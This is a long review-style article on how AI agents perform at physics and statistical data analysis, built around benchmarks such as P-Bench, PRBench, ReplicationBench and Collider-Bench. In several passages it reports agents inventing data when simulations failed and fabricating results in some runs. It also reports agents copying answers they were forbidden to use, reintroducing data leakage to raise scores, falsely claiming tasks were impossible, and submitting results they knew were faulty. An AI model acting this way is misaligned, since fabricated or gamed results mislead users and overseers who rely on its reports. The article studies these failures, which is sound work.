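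The agents then compared data and predictions using only the diagonal of the matrix. This avoids the bias but treats the common error as independent, as was done for the 8.6 in the ten-bin example. After rescaling the predictions and allowing a theoretical uncertainty of 6–20% per bin, they found reduced chi-squared values of 0.35 to 0.56, with p-values near 1. They concluded that the remaining differences were within the uncertainties.

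Values that low suggest that the error bars are too large. Rescaling had already absorbed any shift common to all bins, but the uncertainty on that shift was still included in every bin. Without the theoretical uncertainty, the values were 3.4 to 6.7, so the agents' conclusion depends mainly on how much uncertainty they assigned to the theory.

#### Problems diagnosed but not fixed

Moreno and colleagues consider handling systematic uncertainties one of the agents' strengths. Every report has a table comparing the sources the agents considered with those in published analyses, and the agents identified the right sources even when they couldn't evaluate them all. The most serious errors were contamination in a simulated background, a rank-deficient covariance matrix, and a bias in the strong coupling from using a less exact theoretical calculation. The agents mentioned most of these as limitations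 in their reports.

The agents often didn't fix the problems they identified. Moreno and colleagues call this "correct diagnosis but deferred treatment" and describe it as the most characteristic feature of how the agents worked. In the Z width analysis, the agents explained why the value was low but reported it anyway, with an uncertainty too small to cover the error. Some fixes would have required another analysis of similar size, and the software had no way to make the agents do one. But that doesn't explain the top-quark background, where the agents had already made the measurement they needed.

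Agents can follow up a diagnosis when given that task. In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had an agent find out why detector effects changed a quantity calculated from muon angles in simulated Higgs decays. The agent tested one stage of the analysis at a time, found that the largest single contribution came from a rule that rejected muons with other particles nearby, and then worked out which particles triggered the rule. Humans approved every change to the main analysis, and the study covers a single case.

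### The J/ψ measurement

Cui and colleagues supervised their agent much more closely than the MIT team did. They divided their November 2026 measurement of J/ψ particles into five stages: studying the published method, selecting collisions, fitting, correcting for the detector, and evaluating systematic uncertainties. A physicist reviewed the numbers and plots after each stage.

The agent reproduced 39 of the 44 published cross-sections for proton collisions. The ratios of its values to the published ones average 1.000, with a typical spread of 0.215. The agent had a twelfth as much data, so its statistical uncertainties were about 3.5 times as large. For lead collisions, six ratios range from 0.78 to 1.37 and average 1.158.

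The average of 1.000 is partly luck, because the luminosity, which measures how many collisions could have produced a J/ψ, is uncertain by 11%, and an error in it would shift all 39 results together. Such an error wouldn't show up in the spread between bins. But the two analyses share some calibration, so part of the 11% may cancel in the ratios.

The agent used one trigger, a rule that decides which collisions the detector records. That trigger covered 3.04 of the 35.0 inverse picobarns of luminosity in the data release. Dividing by 35.0 would have made every cross-section 11.5 times too small without changing any of the fits. No reasonable systematic variation covers an error that large, so someone has to check the input itself.

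The six lead results provide less evidence than six independent results would, because five of them use the same 988 candidate particles, divided once by direction and once by how nearly head-on the collisions were. The agreement also depends on some corrections for the crowded conditions in lead collisions, which the researchers could not validate.

The proton comparison also involves overlapping data, because CMS's published result used the same collisions. Adding the two uncertainties in quadrature would treat the results as independent. Cui and colleagues didn't have the information to calculate the correlation, so they divided each difference by the larger of the two uncertainties.

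Moreno and colleagues added their errors in quadrature, although the ALEPH results probably overlap too. If one sample contains the other and all errors are statistical, the variance of the difference is the larger variance minus the smaller. The pull of the Z width would then be −3.8 instead of −3.4.

The physicists set three rules for the systematic uncertainties:

- For alternative versions of the same part of the fit, the agent had to use the largest shift.
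- When several simulated J/ψ particles shared one simulated background collision, it had to keep them together in estimating the statistical uncertainty of the simulation. A thousand particles placed in a hundred backgrounds contain less information than a thousand independent simulations.
- It had to label any source it couldn't evaluate, such as some of the trigger corrections, in the tables and captions.

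#### The sample of 64 errors

After finishing their work, Cui and colleagues searched the saved transcripts and logs and collected 64 errors by the agent. They gave each error one main category, merged repeated discussions of the same error, and left out routine debugging, informative failed tests and external outages. The sample comes from the wider development of the workflow and isn't exhaustive, so it can't provide an error rate. It also includes only errors that left a trace and that someone recognised.

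The researchers describe three recurring kinds of failure, including relying on the fitting program's status messages and carrying a convention from one paper into an analysis that uses a different convention. For example, the proton study measures a J/ψ's flight distance from the average position of the beams, while the lead study measures it from the point of each collision. An agent that mixed these up would still get a distance for every particle.

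The third is accepting archived data without checking what they contain. The public lead data include only the more glancing half of the collisions, so comparing them with published results for head-on collisions would have been invalid. The agent found this restriction in the configuration files during an audit the physicists had asked for.

### The supervised thrust measurement

Badea and colleagues also required a physicist to approve the main decisions: the selection of collisions, the correction for detector blurring, the method for combining systematic uncertainties, and the interpretation. Their thrust distribution agrees well with ALEPH's 2004 result over most of its range, with the largest difference in the highest bin. The agents had the 2004 paper from the start. In one check, the physicists found an unexpected excess of particles in one direction, which they traced to a region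 of the detector.

It is hard to say how much the supervision helped, because the MIT team measured different quantities and didn't run a supervised version for comparison. Badea and colleagues give a good reason for starting with electron–positron data. The uncertainties are a few per cent or less, so a mistake is likely to show. In messier collisions, they note, larger uncertainties can hide an AI system's mistakes, as happened with the MIT agents' value for the strong coupling.

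Human review did not remove every inconsistency from the treatment of correlations. The paper gives this formula for the covariance between bins i and j from each systematic source:

Covᵢⱼ = Δᵢ Δⱼ ρᵢⱼ

where Δᵢ is the size of the shift in bin i and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the statistical errors of the two bins. With this formula, every systematic source has the same correlations as the statistical errors, which fade quickly between distant bins. But the results section describes different correlations for each source, with those from the choice of simulation extending furthest. Both descriptions can't be right for the same matrices.

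A change of simulation moves many bins of the thrust distribution together, like the 5% calibration error in the ten-bin example, but the formula would treat distant bins as nearly independent. Fitting a theory to the distribution would then probably give too small an uncertainty on any parameter that depends on the distribution as a whole.

The total uncertainty has a similar problem. The text describes it as a combination of seven components, but the formula contains only six. The formula has no separate term for the uncertainty from the limited number of simulated collisions, which is larger than the data's statistical uncertainty in every bin. The effect on the total is probably small, because the code may include this term and the uncertainty from the choice of simulation is larger over most of the range. Agents drafted most of the paper and physicists reviewed it, but comparing the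 formula with the list of components would have exposed the mismatch.

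## Choosing and running a statistical test

The thrust and J/ψ analyses aim to measure a quantity, but many others aim to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a treatment reduces depression or whether a coating makes a sensor less noisy. Analysts usually answer such questions with a hypothesis test. They start from a null hypothesis, typically that there is no effect, and calculate a p-value assuming that it is true. If the p-value is below a limit chosen beforehand, commonly 0.05, they reject the null hypothesis.

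### From a question to a decision

Suppose a laboratory measures the noise of 20 coated and 20 uncoated sensors, three times each. To test the coating, an analyst has to:

1. turn the question into a hypothesis about a specific quantity, here the mean noise
2. work out the structure of the data, especially which readings are independent
3. check the assumptions behind the possible tests, such as the absence of extreme outliers
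4. choose a test that suits the question and the data
5. compute the p-value
6. interpret it and draw a conclusion about the coating

One mistake at step 2 can reverse the conclusion even if every other step is right. If the analyst treats the 60 readings in each group as independent, the two means might differ by 2.5 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. But readings from the same sensor tend to resemble each other. If their correlation is 0.5, the variance of each mean is twice what the analyst assumed (1 + (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 2). The difference is then only 1.8 standard errors, and the p-value is about 0.08. The analyst can avoid the problem by averaging each sensor's three readings and comparing the 20 averages in one group with the 20 in the other.

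Three benchmarks from 2026 cover different parts of this sequence. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine that each supply a hypothesis and a data file but no method. *StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combines 404 closed questions, which have a definite answer, with 30 open modelling projects. *SLEUTHBENCH* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find patterns planted in public data tables.

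| Benchmark | Steps left to the agent | What counts towards the score |
|---|---|---|
| P-Bench | 2 to 6 | The p-value and the decision |
| StatABench, closed questions | Mostly 4 to 6 | The final answer |
| StatABench, open projects | All six | The quality of the written report |
| SleuthBench | 2 to 5, and in half the questions part of 1 | The column, value or rows that the agent names |

### Choosing a method for a stated hypothesis

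One P-Bench task uses a trial that offered phone-based therapy to elderly people living alone in India. The agent has to decide whether therapy without cash support reduced depression three weeks later. The data have 3,009 rows for 1,113 participants because the researchers assessed most of them more than once. The reference analysis uses a mixed-effects model, which accounts for repeated measurements of the same person. It gives a p-value of 0.876, so there is no evidence of an effect.

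Miao and colleagues took the tasks from published papers and biostatistics course notes. They ran a reference analysis to get each answer, and experts checked the answers. The tasks require 17 kinds of method, and no single kind accounts for more than 19% of the tasks. The 222 hard tasks either require a method that must be specified carefully or contain a deliberate problem, such as added outliers.

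An agent can reach the right decision with a poor p-value, so there are two scores. The stricter one converts each p-value to a number of standard deviations,

z(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and requires the agent's z to be within 0.5 of the reference. If the reference p-value is 0.04, the agent's must be between 0.011 and 0.05. In the table, Fisher-R1-14B is the small model Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B after Miao and colleagues had trained it on hypothesis tests.

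| Model | Easy: right decision | Easy: p-value also close | Hard: right decision | Hard: p-value also close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

GPT-5.4 made the right decision 58.3% of the time on the hard tasks, which is a poor result because a coin toss would be right half the time. In nearly half of those right decisions, its p-value was far from the correct value. GPT-5.4 attempted each task three times, and on 32% of the hard tasks it made the wrong decision in all three attempts. Coin tosses would do this on only 12.5% of tasks, so GPT-5.4 must be repeating many of its mistakes from run to run. It dates from March 2026, and newer models would probably do better.

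The strict scores probably understate the models' ability somewhat, because each task has only one reference analysis. In a study of seriously ill patients, the reference analysis used 5,732 of the 9,105 patients after filtering and handling missing values. An analyst could reasonably estimate the missing values instead, which might keep more patients and change the p-value. Miao and colleagues left the choice of method out of their training reward because several methods can be defensible, and the same objection applies to their scoring.

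The best-documented error comes from a cancer genomics task on whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to its purity, the share of the sample that consists of cancer cells. GPT-5.4 noticed a few extreme points in the data but fitted a straight line anyway, and reported a highly significant relationship that those points had created. The relationship was not significant in a Spearman test, which replaces each value with its rank.

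A single outlier can produce a strong correlation. Nine points in a square grid, with x and y each equal to −1, 0 or 1, have no correlation. Adding a tenth point at (10, 10) raises the Pearson correlation to 0.94, with a p-value below 0.0001. The Spearman rank correlation is only 0.29, with a p-value of about 0.4.

The right method can also depend on what the user needs. One training task compares response times for 200 requests to two groups of servers. A Mann–Whitney test, which uses ranks, gives a p-value of 0.018, while Welch's t-test, which compares means, gives 0.071. The training data treat the t-test as the naive choice, which is fair because the task concerns the whole distribution of response times. But someone who pays for total server time would care about the mean. If the user doesn't specify which matters, the agent will choose, and a reader who sees only one p-value won't know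 that the other test gave a different result.

### What training improved

Miao and colleagues generated 8,642 artificial tasks whose answers they could compute. The small models first imitated analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then practised on their own, with 90% of the reward depending on how close the p-value was to the correct one and 10% on the decision. The 7-billion-parameter model's strict score on hard tasks rose from 13.2% before training to 14.3% with imitation alone, 25.2% with practice alone and 30.6% with both.

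They also compared one attempt per task before and after training. An operational failure is a breakdown in carrying out the analysis, not a statistical mistake. The last row of the table is 425 minus the other two rows.

| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision and close p-value | 124 | 212 |
| Operational failure | 185 | 36 |
| Other wrong result | 116 | 177 |

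The trained model gets many more tasks right, mainly because it has fewer operational failures. Among tasks without an operational failure, its success rate barely changed, from 52% to 54%. It may now be finishing harder tasks, which would hide some improvement in its statistical skill, and it did choose the wrong method less often (29 times instead of 50). But the number of tasks it finished with a wrong result rose by half, and users will find those errors harder to notice than operational failures.

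Of the trained model's 213 remaining errors, 78 came from misspecifying the statistical model or study design and 65 from mishandling problems in the data. Miao and colleagues found no case in which the p-value was wrong when the sample, the quantity being estimated and the statistical model were all correct. Step 5, the computation, therefore needs the least checking.

### Statistical errors and software errors

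In a typical closed question in StatABench, the model is given the mean and standard deviation of the mileage of 16 tyres and has to calculate a 99% confidence interval for the variance. In 198 of the 404 questions, the model has to pick a suitable function from a toolkit of 35 and choose the right settings. GPT-5.1 scored 68.6% overall, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 66.3%, and the best open-weight model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 60.6%. Every model did worse on the questions that needed the toolkit.

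Zhu and colleagues attribute the differences between models mainly to statistical errors. Their evidence is 38 toolkit questions that Qwen2.5-72B answered correctly and DeepSeek-V3 did not. DeepSeek-V3 called the wrong function or none in 19 of them, ran the right function but drew the wrong conclusion in nine, and made formatting or execution mistakes in the other ten. If the first two groups are counted as statistical errors, such errors account for 74% of the 38 failures.

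An appendix to the same paper gives nearly the opposite interpretation. It combines the 19 function errors with the ten execution errors and suggests that the basic software limited DeepSeek-V3's performance. The other results support this view. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same model in CrewAI, a framework for coordinating agents, its score on the toolkit questions rose from 53.5% to 85.4%. Better software would hardly add 32 points if the model couldn't choose the right test. In any case, 38 selected failures by one model from 2024 can't establish that most failures are statistical.

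The 30 open projects come from mathematical modelling contests. Each requires the agent to clean the data, choose and run methods, and write a report. The better of two agent systems, MathModelAgent, averaged 61.86 out of 100. Both systems used DeepSeek-V3, so the score reflects an old model.

The score of 61.86 is the average of the grades Gemini 3 Pro gave the reports on seven aspects. It is not a percentage of correct answers, because the projects have none. The lowest grade was 14.5 for innovation, which matters little to someone who needs a sound analysis. Without it the average would be about 70. The highest was 91 for practicality and scientific validity, but Gemini's agreement with the human graders on that aspect was barely better than chance. Agreement was much better on how well the analysis used the data, and that grade, 56.5, is probably the most informative of the seven.

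### Finding an effect nobody has named

P-Bench tasks specify which relationship to test. Analysts often have only a table and a general question, and must first search for a relationship to test. The ability to do this is hard to measure with public data, partly because models may have memorized the data during training. *DSGym* also found that agents can solve many data-science benchmark tasks without using the data.

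Jia and colleagues got around this by altering real tables. In one type of task, their program picks a numerical column and adds an effect that makes the outcome highest at some middle value of that column. A separate check confirms that the pattern is detectable, and the agent must then name the column and the value at the peak. The benchmark has 17 such question types, eight on data quality and nine on how columns affect the outcome. Agents answered 140 questions, half in technical language and half in business language, about tables of 1,000 rows.

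| Model, with Python only | Data-quality questions | Questions about effects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.5% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.2% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.6% | 18.8% |
| Average of all six models tested | 83.8% | 41.9% |

The agents were good at spotting faulty data but often missed effects. They got 51.0% of the questions about effects right when these were worded in technical language, which often named the type of analysis needed, but only 32.8% when they were worded in business language. Jia and colleagues then gave the agents ready-made summaries, including a fitted curve for each column's effect. The average score on these questions rose from 41.9% to 68.0%, and most of the gap between the two wordings disappeared. The agents could already have made these summaries themselves in Python, so a user can probably get some of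 the same benefit by requiring a plot or fitted curve for every column before the agent answers.

Some numerical answers may be counted wrong only because of how the benchmark scores them. An answer must be within 5% of the reference value, whatever the uncertainty in the data. This allows an error of 1 degree for a peak at 20 °C, but nearly 15 degrees if the same temperature is recorded in kelvin (293 K). The reference value for a peak is averaged from two fitted curves, and another reasonable curve could peak more than 5% away from it. A better rule would compare the agent's error with the uncertainty in the peak's position.

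### Data leakage

To test how well a model predicts new data, analysts often set aside part of their data as a test set, train the model on the rest, and measure its accuracy on the test set. Data leakage occurs when the model has access to information it would not have in real use, which makes the measured accuracy too high.

Suppose half of a large batch of resistors fail within a year, for reasons unrelated to anything in the data file. No model can do better than 50%. But suppose 30% of the resistors in the test set also appear, through duplicated rows, in the training set. A model that copies the outcome of the most similar training row gets all of those right, and half of the others:

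0.30 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.65

The model appears to be 65% accurate on the test set of 200 resistors. This is more than four standard deviations above chance, so a significance test would strongly support the false conclusion that the model has the ability being tested.

Leakage takes other forms as well. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for machine-learning research, describes a prominent study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. It also describes rescaling the training and test data together, which lets information about the test set into the training data. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compared five kinds of leakage, each against a clean analysis of the same data, and found that the largest and most consistent gains came from using the outcomes or reusing test rows directly. Preparing the data without looking at the outcomes,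 as in rescaling, could have a small effect in either direction.

Human researchers make the same mistakes. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) reanalyzed research on predicting civil wars and found that every paper that claimed an advantage for complex models over simple ones failed to reproduce because of leakage. Reading the papers would not have revealed any of the errors.

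Another cause of leakage in agents' analyses is that users often tell them to get the highest score they can. *LeakBench* (2026), which tests agents on clinical prediction, warns that an agent given this instruction can reintroduce leakage while improving its score. An October 2026 audit of agents' solutions to 220 data-science tasks found at least one methodological failure in most of them, even with stronger models and more elaborate software. Solutions with leakage tended to have higher accuracy. The audit's findings come from SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), a pair of AI-written summaries that give no exact rates, so they support the direction of the effect but not its size.

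*LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) describes agents that built models to predict market returns and stated how well they expected them to do. Each target covered 20 days, so neighbouring periods shared much of the same information. In 26 of the 28 runs where agents tested their model on randomly chosen periods, they claimed a score more than 0.2 above the one they later got. Claude Sonnet tested this way in 18 of 35 runs in the main part of the study, compared with five for Claude Opus and none for Claude Fable. Several Opus and Fable agents recognised that information could leak from training to test periods and kept neighbouring periods apart. When the instructions prescribed a gap between training and test periods, no claim was more than 0.049 too high. One sentence in the prompt can therefore prevent most of this problem, but the user has to know that the periods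 overlap.

### Perfect scores on short questions

Other evidence shows rapid progress. In November 2026, Plotly's *Two Years of LLM Progress on Data Analysis* reported how 22 older models did on the 43-question exam that the company uses for new ones. Plotly sells analytics software that works with any language model, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models have become good at data analysis. But it used the same questions, software and grading for every model, which makes the comparison over time much fairer than one between separate studies.

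| Kind of question | Number | GPT-4o (Nov 2024) | GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (Jul 2026) | GPT-6.1 Sol (Sep 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytics | 20 | 13 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Ambiguous | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Impossible requests | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Data quality | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Statistics traps | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Hidden needles | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 43 | 20 | 35 | 39 | 43 |

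GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Hydrogen also passed all 43. The "hidden needles" were the last questions that models managed to answer correctly, which fits the SleuthBench finding that agents are weakest when they have to search.

A model with a perfect score on a short exam may still make a fair number of errors on similar questions. A model that passes 93% of such questions in the long run would get all 43 right about one time in twenty, and one that passes only 55% of questions like the five statistics traps would get all five right about as often. Once several models have perfect scores, the exam also can't rank them. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) explains that pass-or-fail grading gives the same credit to a run that barely passes and one that does far better.

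Short questions also leave fewer decisions to the model. In an open analysis, it may have to decide which table is authoritative, what counts as a customer and which months to leave out. If an analysis needs ten such decisions and the model makes each one correctly 95% of the time, it will get all ten right only about 60% of the time, assuming its mistakes are independent.

*Argo-Bench* (2026) tests recent models on open-ended analyses of business data. Many failed runs applied sound methods to the wrong record, objective or quantity. In one set of tasks, agents had to cut $9.6 million from a delivery platform's courier bonuses. The platform pays these bonuses to avoid higher pay at busy times, so cutting the wrong ones costs money elsewhere. One plan lost $86,281 overall, while an equal cut everywhere would have saved $400,000. Given the same prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 worked out how the two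 kinds of pay were connected and saved $3.09 million of a possible $3.12 million. Runs that passed had checked definitions against a second source.

Agents can also notice a problem without acting on it, as in the MIT study and the tumour task. In *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots*, Couch (2026) reports that the best score on a test of reading plots with surprising results rose from 9% in March 2025 to 73% in June 2026, but that agents still don't reliably use surprising evidence in their analyses.

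An agent's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether this has happened. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) found that agents' confidence poorly matched how well their conclusions held up under reasonable changes to the analysis. The forecasts in *Argo-Bench* were also overconfident. Agents gave 80% intervals for 4,553 series of forecasts, but only 44.8% of the intervals contained the actual value. If the errors were normally distributed, the intervals would have had to be about 2.2 times as wide to reach 80% coverage.

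## Reproducing a published physics analysis from start to finish

Reproducing a published result is harder for an agent than a test of a single step, where it begins from a clean starting point. The agent has to complete the whole analysis, from reading the paper to producing the final number, and most steps build on earlier ones.

### How small error rates compound

Suppose an analysis has twenty steps and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is

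0.98²⁰ = 0.67

so one analysis in three contains a mistake. For only one analysis in twenty to contain a mistake, the agent would have to get 389 steps right out of every 390.

Mistakes cluster in difficult analyses, so the steps are not independent. An agent might make no mistakes on nine 20-step analyses out of ten but get only 80% of the steps right on the tenth, where the method is unfamiliar. It would still average 98% per step, but 90% of its analyses would be correct, compared with the 67% expected if each step had an independent 98% chance of being right.

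*SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 64 research-level coding problems with 287 steps in all, and the scores show this clustering. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages, and the calculation in the last column treats all the problems as equally long.

| Model | Failed steps | Problems containing a failed step | Expected if failures were independent |
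|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 | 6 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 14 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45 | 19 | 34 |

Some problems were probably harder than others for these models, and an early mistake can carry into later steps, so errors cluster in the same analyses. For a given average error rate, this clustering leaves more analyses entirely correct, but the average then understates how often a model errs on an unusual or difficult analysis.

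Agents also repair some of their mistakes. If an agent fixes half of them, its reliability per step rises from 98% to 99%, and 82% of its analyses are correct. But agents mostly fix the mistakes that produce an error message. If three-quarters of an agent's mistakes crash the program and it repairs all of those, 90% of its analyses are correct, and the mistakes in the other 10% produced no error message.

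In *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*, Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues (2025) measured how reliably language models completed separate stages of a real analysis. They used public data from ATLAS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider, to look for Higgs bosons that decay into two photons. One copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave instructions, and another wrote the code. The pair attempted each stage 219 times, with up to five rounds of correction per attempt.

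| Stage | Success rate | Most common error |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | 58% | All data weights set to zero (41 of 93 failures) |
| Separating signal from background | 88% | Intermediate file not found (13 of 25) |
| Sorting collisions into categories | 74% | Faulty function call (26 of 57) |

Multiplying the three rates gives a 38% chance of completing the whole analysis. This is only an estimate, because the researchers scored each stage separately and a mistake in one could not affect the next. Further rounds of correction rarely helped, so an agent that has failed five times probably doesn't understand some part of the task.

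The most common error in the first stage can occur without causing a crash. A weight sets how much each collision counts, so collisions with zero weight add nothing to any total. The researchers detected such errors by requiring the output to match a reference solution exactly, but someone doing a new analysis wouldn't have a reference solution.

They also tried other models, 20 in total. The GPT-5 and Gemini families had the highest success rates on most steps, and only nine models completed every step at least once. Most models had only about ten attempts per step, so a success rate of 80% would have a standard uncertainty of about 13 percentage points. All these models are now old, so the rates are more useful for showing where an analysis fails than for predicting how a current model would do.

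### From understanding a method to getting its numbers

PRBench, the set of 30 physics papers introduced earlier, scores an agent's understanding separately from its results. Experts from more than 20 research groups at Peking University first reproduced the papers' results. Qiu and colleagues then gave each agent a paper and a list of required outputs, and the agent had to write all the code from scratch. Each agent attempted every task three times. A language model graded the attempts using the experts' code, data and scoring rules.

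| Model and software | Understanding | Code | Data accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | 78% | 43% | 21% | 34% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | 72% | 36% | 16% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 in OpenCode | 62% | 22% | 11% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 in OpenCode | 63% | 19% | 9% | 18.5% |
| Minimax 2.7 in OpenCode | 56% | 16% | 10% | 18% |
| GLM-5 in OpenCode | 51% | 19% | 11% | 18% |

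Data accuracy makes up 60% of the overall score, code 30%, understanding 5%, and completeness (whether the agent delivered everything required) 5%. An attempt counted as a complete success only if all four scores were above 90%, and no agent achieved this on any task. With only 30 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of nearly 10% could have had no successes by chance.

Small coding mistakes explain much of the gap between understanding and data accuracy. In a task on laser pulses, the agent left out a reordering step before a Fourier transform, which shifted the pulse by 500 femtoseconds, almost entirely out of the time window the agent was supposed to plot. In a task on lattice calculations of the strong force, the agent read the symbol k as a parameter common in modern software, but the paper used it for a different quantity.

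Checking only the easiest results could miss such a failure. In a nuclear physics task, the agent replaced a full self-consistent calculation with a simpler one that kept the nuclear potential fixed. The total binding energies and radii were still reasonably accurate. But the energies of individual particles, which depend on the part the agent left out, were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts (MeV), against a tolerance of 0.5 MeV.

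Qiu and colleagues found that the agents almost never traced a strange result back to its cause. The agents usually accepted the output, and in several tasks they invented data when the simulation failed. Their debugging therefore did little to fix errors that produced no error message. Simple tests, such as running the laser-pulse code on a pulse whose position was already known, could have caught some of these errors.

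PRBench is indirect evidence about data analysis, because its papers depend mainly on simulations and numerical calculations. It dates from March 2026, and no results from newer models on the same tasks seem to be available. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, points out that a test run only once shows how models performed at that time, not whether they have improved. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions that researchers have rerun, the best score rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026.

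The closest recent test is *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which has 93 reproduction tasks from several disciplines.

| Model | Average partial score | Tasks reproduced in full |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 13 of 93 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58% | 12 of 93 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% | 11 of 93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 9 of 93 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53% | 7 of 93 |

These models can complete some reproductions, but the tasks differ from PRBench's, so the increase from zero to 14% does not measure progress. The weak point is similar, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 53% for validation, compared with 73% for modelling and 69% for execution. Average scores also varied by subject, from 34% for radio-frequency filters and related surfaces to 84% for computational materials science.

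*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), an astrophysics test, relies more on real data. It divides 20 peer-reviewed papers into 111 tasks, most written by one of the paper's own authors. Agents received the data and the paper with its results removed, and had up to six hours.

ReplicationBench is also unusual in checking some uncertainties. One task requires the agent to report the positions of three peaks in the distribution of black-hole masses, with the lower and upper bounds of a 90% interval for each. The agent gets credit only if all nine numbers are within the tolerance.

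The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 22%. Taking its best result from several attempts raised this to 39%, so it could do many of the tasks only some of the time. A user without the answers couldn't choose the best attempt this way. Some models also stopped early, wrongly claiming a task was impossible or needed too much computing. The typical run lasted 40 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 and two minutes for o4-mini, which had the lowest score.

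Testing agents on published papers can also overstate their ability. Sonnet 4.5 got about 5% of the answers right without being able to run code, by guessing or from memory. When Ye and colleagues left the results in the papers, some agents copied the values, which the instructions prohibited, and so scored at least 15 to 20 percentage points higher.

### The right shape and the wrong total

Particle physics shows more precisely where some of the numerical errors come from. Faroughy, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Collider-Bench*, based ten tasks on four searches for hypothetical particles by the CMS collaboration. For each task, the agent simulates collisions that produce the particle, applies the paper's selection rules, and predicts how many collisions would end up in each bin of a histogram. The score compares its predictions ŷₖ with the published values yₖ:

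d = √[ Σₖ (ŷₖ − yₖ)² / Σₖ yₖ² ]

A perfect prediction has d = 0. Predicting zero in every bin gives d = 1, and so does predicting twice the right number in every bin.

For comparison, a physicist supervised Claude Opus 4.7 on the same tasks. The agent wrote most of the code, while the physicist chose the next step and checked that the results were plausible. The worst of these supervised results had d = 0.33, which became the pass mark for agents working alone. The table shows the number of tasks on which each agent's average error over its runs was below 0.33. The last column applies the same pass mark to the histogram's shape, ignoring the total.

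| Model | Full prediction below 0.33 | Shape alone below 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The formula for the predicted number of collisions explains why the shape is easier:

ŷₖ ≈ L σ β (Aε)ₖ

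L is the dataset's luminosity. The cross-section σ measures how often the collisions produce the particle, and β is the fraction of those particles that decay in the required way. The last factor, (Aε)ₖ, is the fraction of simulated collisions that pass the selection and fall in bin k. Only this factor changes from bin to bin, so an error in any other factor leaves the shape unchanged.

In one task, Opus 4.7 reproduced the shape with an average error of only 0.04, but its average error on the full prediction was 11.3, which means its totals were about twelve times too large on average. A plot scaled to show only the shape would have hidden this error. Faroughy and colleagues trace several normalisation errors to agents calculating the cross-section for the wrong process or particle mass, or failing to carry it through to the final histogram.

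A physicist would probably catch an error this large by estimating the expected total before looking at the histogram. The user can divide the agent's total by Lσβ to get the fraction of collisions that must have passed the selection, then compare it with the fraction in the simulation. This works only if the user looks up L, σ and β independently, because the agent's values may contain the mistake.

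The comparison with a physicist is not entirely fair, because the supervised work included checking the predictions against the published values, which the agents working alone weren't allowed to see. Some of the physicist's advantage may have come from knowing the answer. But the pass mark is lenient, because it is the worst of the ten supervised results.

The time limit does not explain most of the failures. Agents had 2.5 hours per task, but GPT-5.5 finished in 34 minutes on average and Opus 4.7 in 40. In one run, though, Opus found that the simulated detector was recording an invisible particle as visible. It corrected the code but submitted results from the faulty version because the new simulation hadn't finished.

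Each agent attempted each task three times, while the collider measurements by Moreno and colleagues were single runs. The predictions were unstable across repeats. In one task, Opus's error averaged 1.43 with a standard deviation of 1.25. The averages exclude fabricated results. A language model checked 364 runs and identified fabrication in 6% of them, mostly in runs by Haiku 4.5.

### Searching for an unknown signal

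When agents search for something new, they have no published total to match. Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Discovery*, tested agents on such a search using simulated data from a public competition. One sample mixed 772 collisions that produced a new particle with 121,352 ordinary collisions. The agents also received a second sample with only ordinary collisions, and had to report whether the first contained anything new.

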